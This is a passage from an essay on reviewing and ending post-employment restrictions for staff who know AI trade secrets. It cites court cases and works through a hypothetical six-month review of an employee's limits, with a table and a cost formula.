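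One answer to this is to require real proof that rivals still don't know the secret. Hearing nothing about a leak is not proof, and if the reviewer has learned nothing new, the original end date is still the best one. A rival recently paying for an experiment that the secret would have made pointless would be better evidence. The other answer is that a secret that keeps surviving probably has a longer half-life than anyone assumed. For most staff, a confidentiality duty should then replace the time-limited restriction. A limit on renewals would force that change. One renewal, no longer than the original term, seems enough for almost any AI method.

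### Signs that a procedure is failing

Renewal without new evidence is the easiest failure to spot, because each year's paperwork looks like the last. An organisation can also check its renewal rate. If it renews 98% of its restrictions, either it chose its cases extremely well or it has stopped reviewing them.

When people with very different knowledge are restricted for the same length of time, someone has usually set the length by job title or grade. In the 2018 case, Aleksandr Yenin had known the details of secret informants, whose lives could depend on his silence, while Aleksandr Burnayev had seen a file about stolen property. Both faced bans lasting years, and the reviewing courts checked little more than whether each man had once had access to secrets.

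Without a reliable last-access date, nobody can say when a restriction should end. Bartik claimed that he had seen almost nothing secret since 1989, but the government counted from 1996, when he returned his notebooks. The seven-year gap between those dates is longer than the ban itself. The return date shows when a person could last have read a notebook, but they may have stopped reading it long before then.

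It is also a bad sign if an employer trusted someone to travel while their knowledge was fresh, then restricted them once it had started to go out of date. There may be a good explanation, such as an escort on official trips, but the employer should have to give it.

### Karin Holt's review at month six

Suppose Holt lives somewhere that allows her limit, and that her old employer has paid her since she left. Her review falls on 31 March 2027, six months after her last access to the training recipe. In February another developer published a paper containing the same change to the training rule. The paper also gives the proportions of the main kinds of data used to train a similar model, and they nearly match those Holt remembers. It leaves out how the proportions change in the last weeks of training.

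Holt's broad limit was to end early if someone published the data proportions. She says a paper has revealed them, but the company says the condition hasn't been met because the paper is incomplete. The reviewer estimates that the missing part is worth a fifth of the whole.

| Item | Evidence on 31 March 2027 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Change to the training rule | Published in full, with code | No further limit |
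| 4. Data proportions | Mostly published | Broad limit ends; confidentiality duty covers the rest |
| 5. Measurements for stopping a failing run | Unpublished and still in use | She may not set stopping rules for training runs until 30 September 2027 |
| 6. Failed architecture test | No comparable test published; two rivals have recently tried the architecture at small scale | Narrow limit starts now and ends on publication, or on 30 September 2029 at the latest |

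By the formula, the broad limit is no longer worth keeping for item 4. Publication cuts qV/c for the data proportions from 50 months to 10. After six months with a four-month half-life, the expected loss has fallen to the equivalent of about 3.5 months of the broad limit's burden. Keeping that limit for one more month would reduce the loss by about 0.6 of a month's burden. Item 6 justifies the narrow limit in any case, at a fifth of the burden, so keeping the broad limit as well would add 0.8 of a month's burden, more than it would save.

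The company objects that the missing part must still be secret, because nobody has mentioned it. If the company could prove this, the full 10 months' worth would still be at stake, and the broad limit should last until mid-August. Even then, the extra months would improve the total by less than two months' worth. The company has no other evidence, so the reviewer ends the broad limit six months early.

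Holt can start work at a competitor the next day, and her pay from the old employer stops. It resumes if a new employer withdraws an offer because of the remaining limits. The reviewer also updates the rest of her inventory. The release date in item 8 is no longer secret because the model came out in February. The company has repaired the software flaw in item 9. At the next review, on 30 September 2027, the company must show again that a rival is still interested in the failed architecture.
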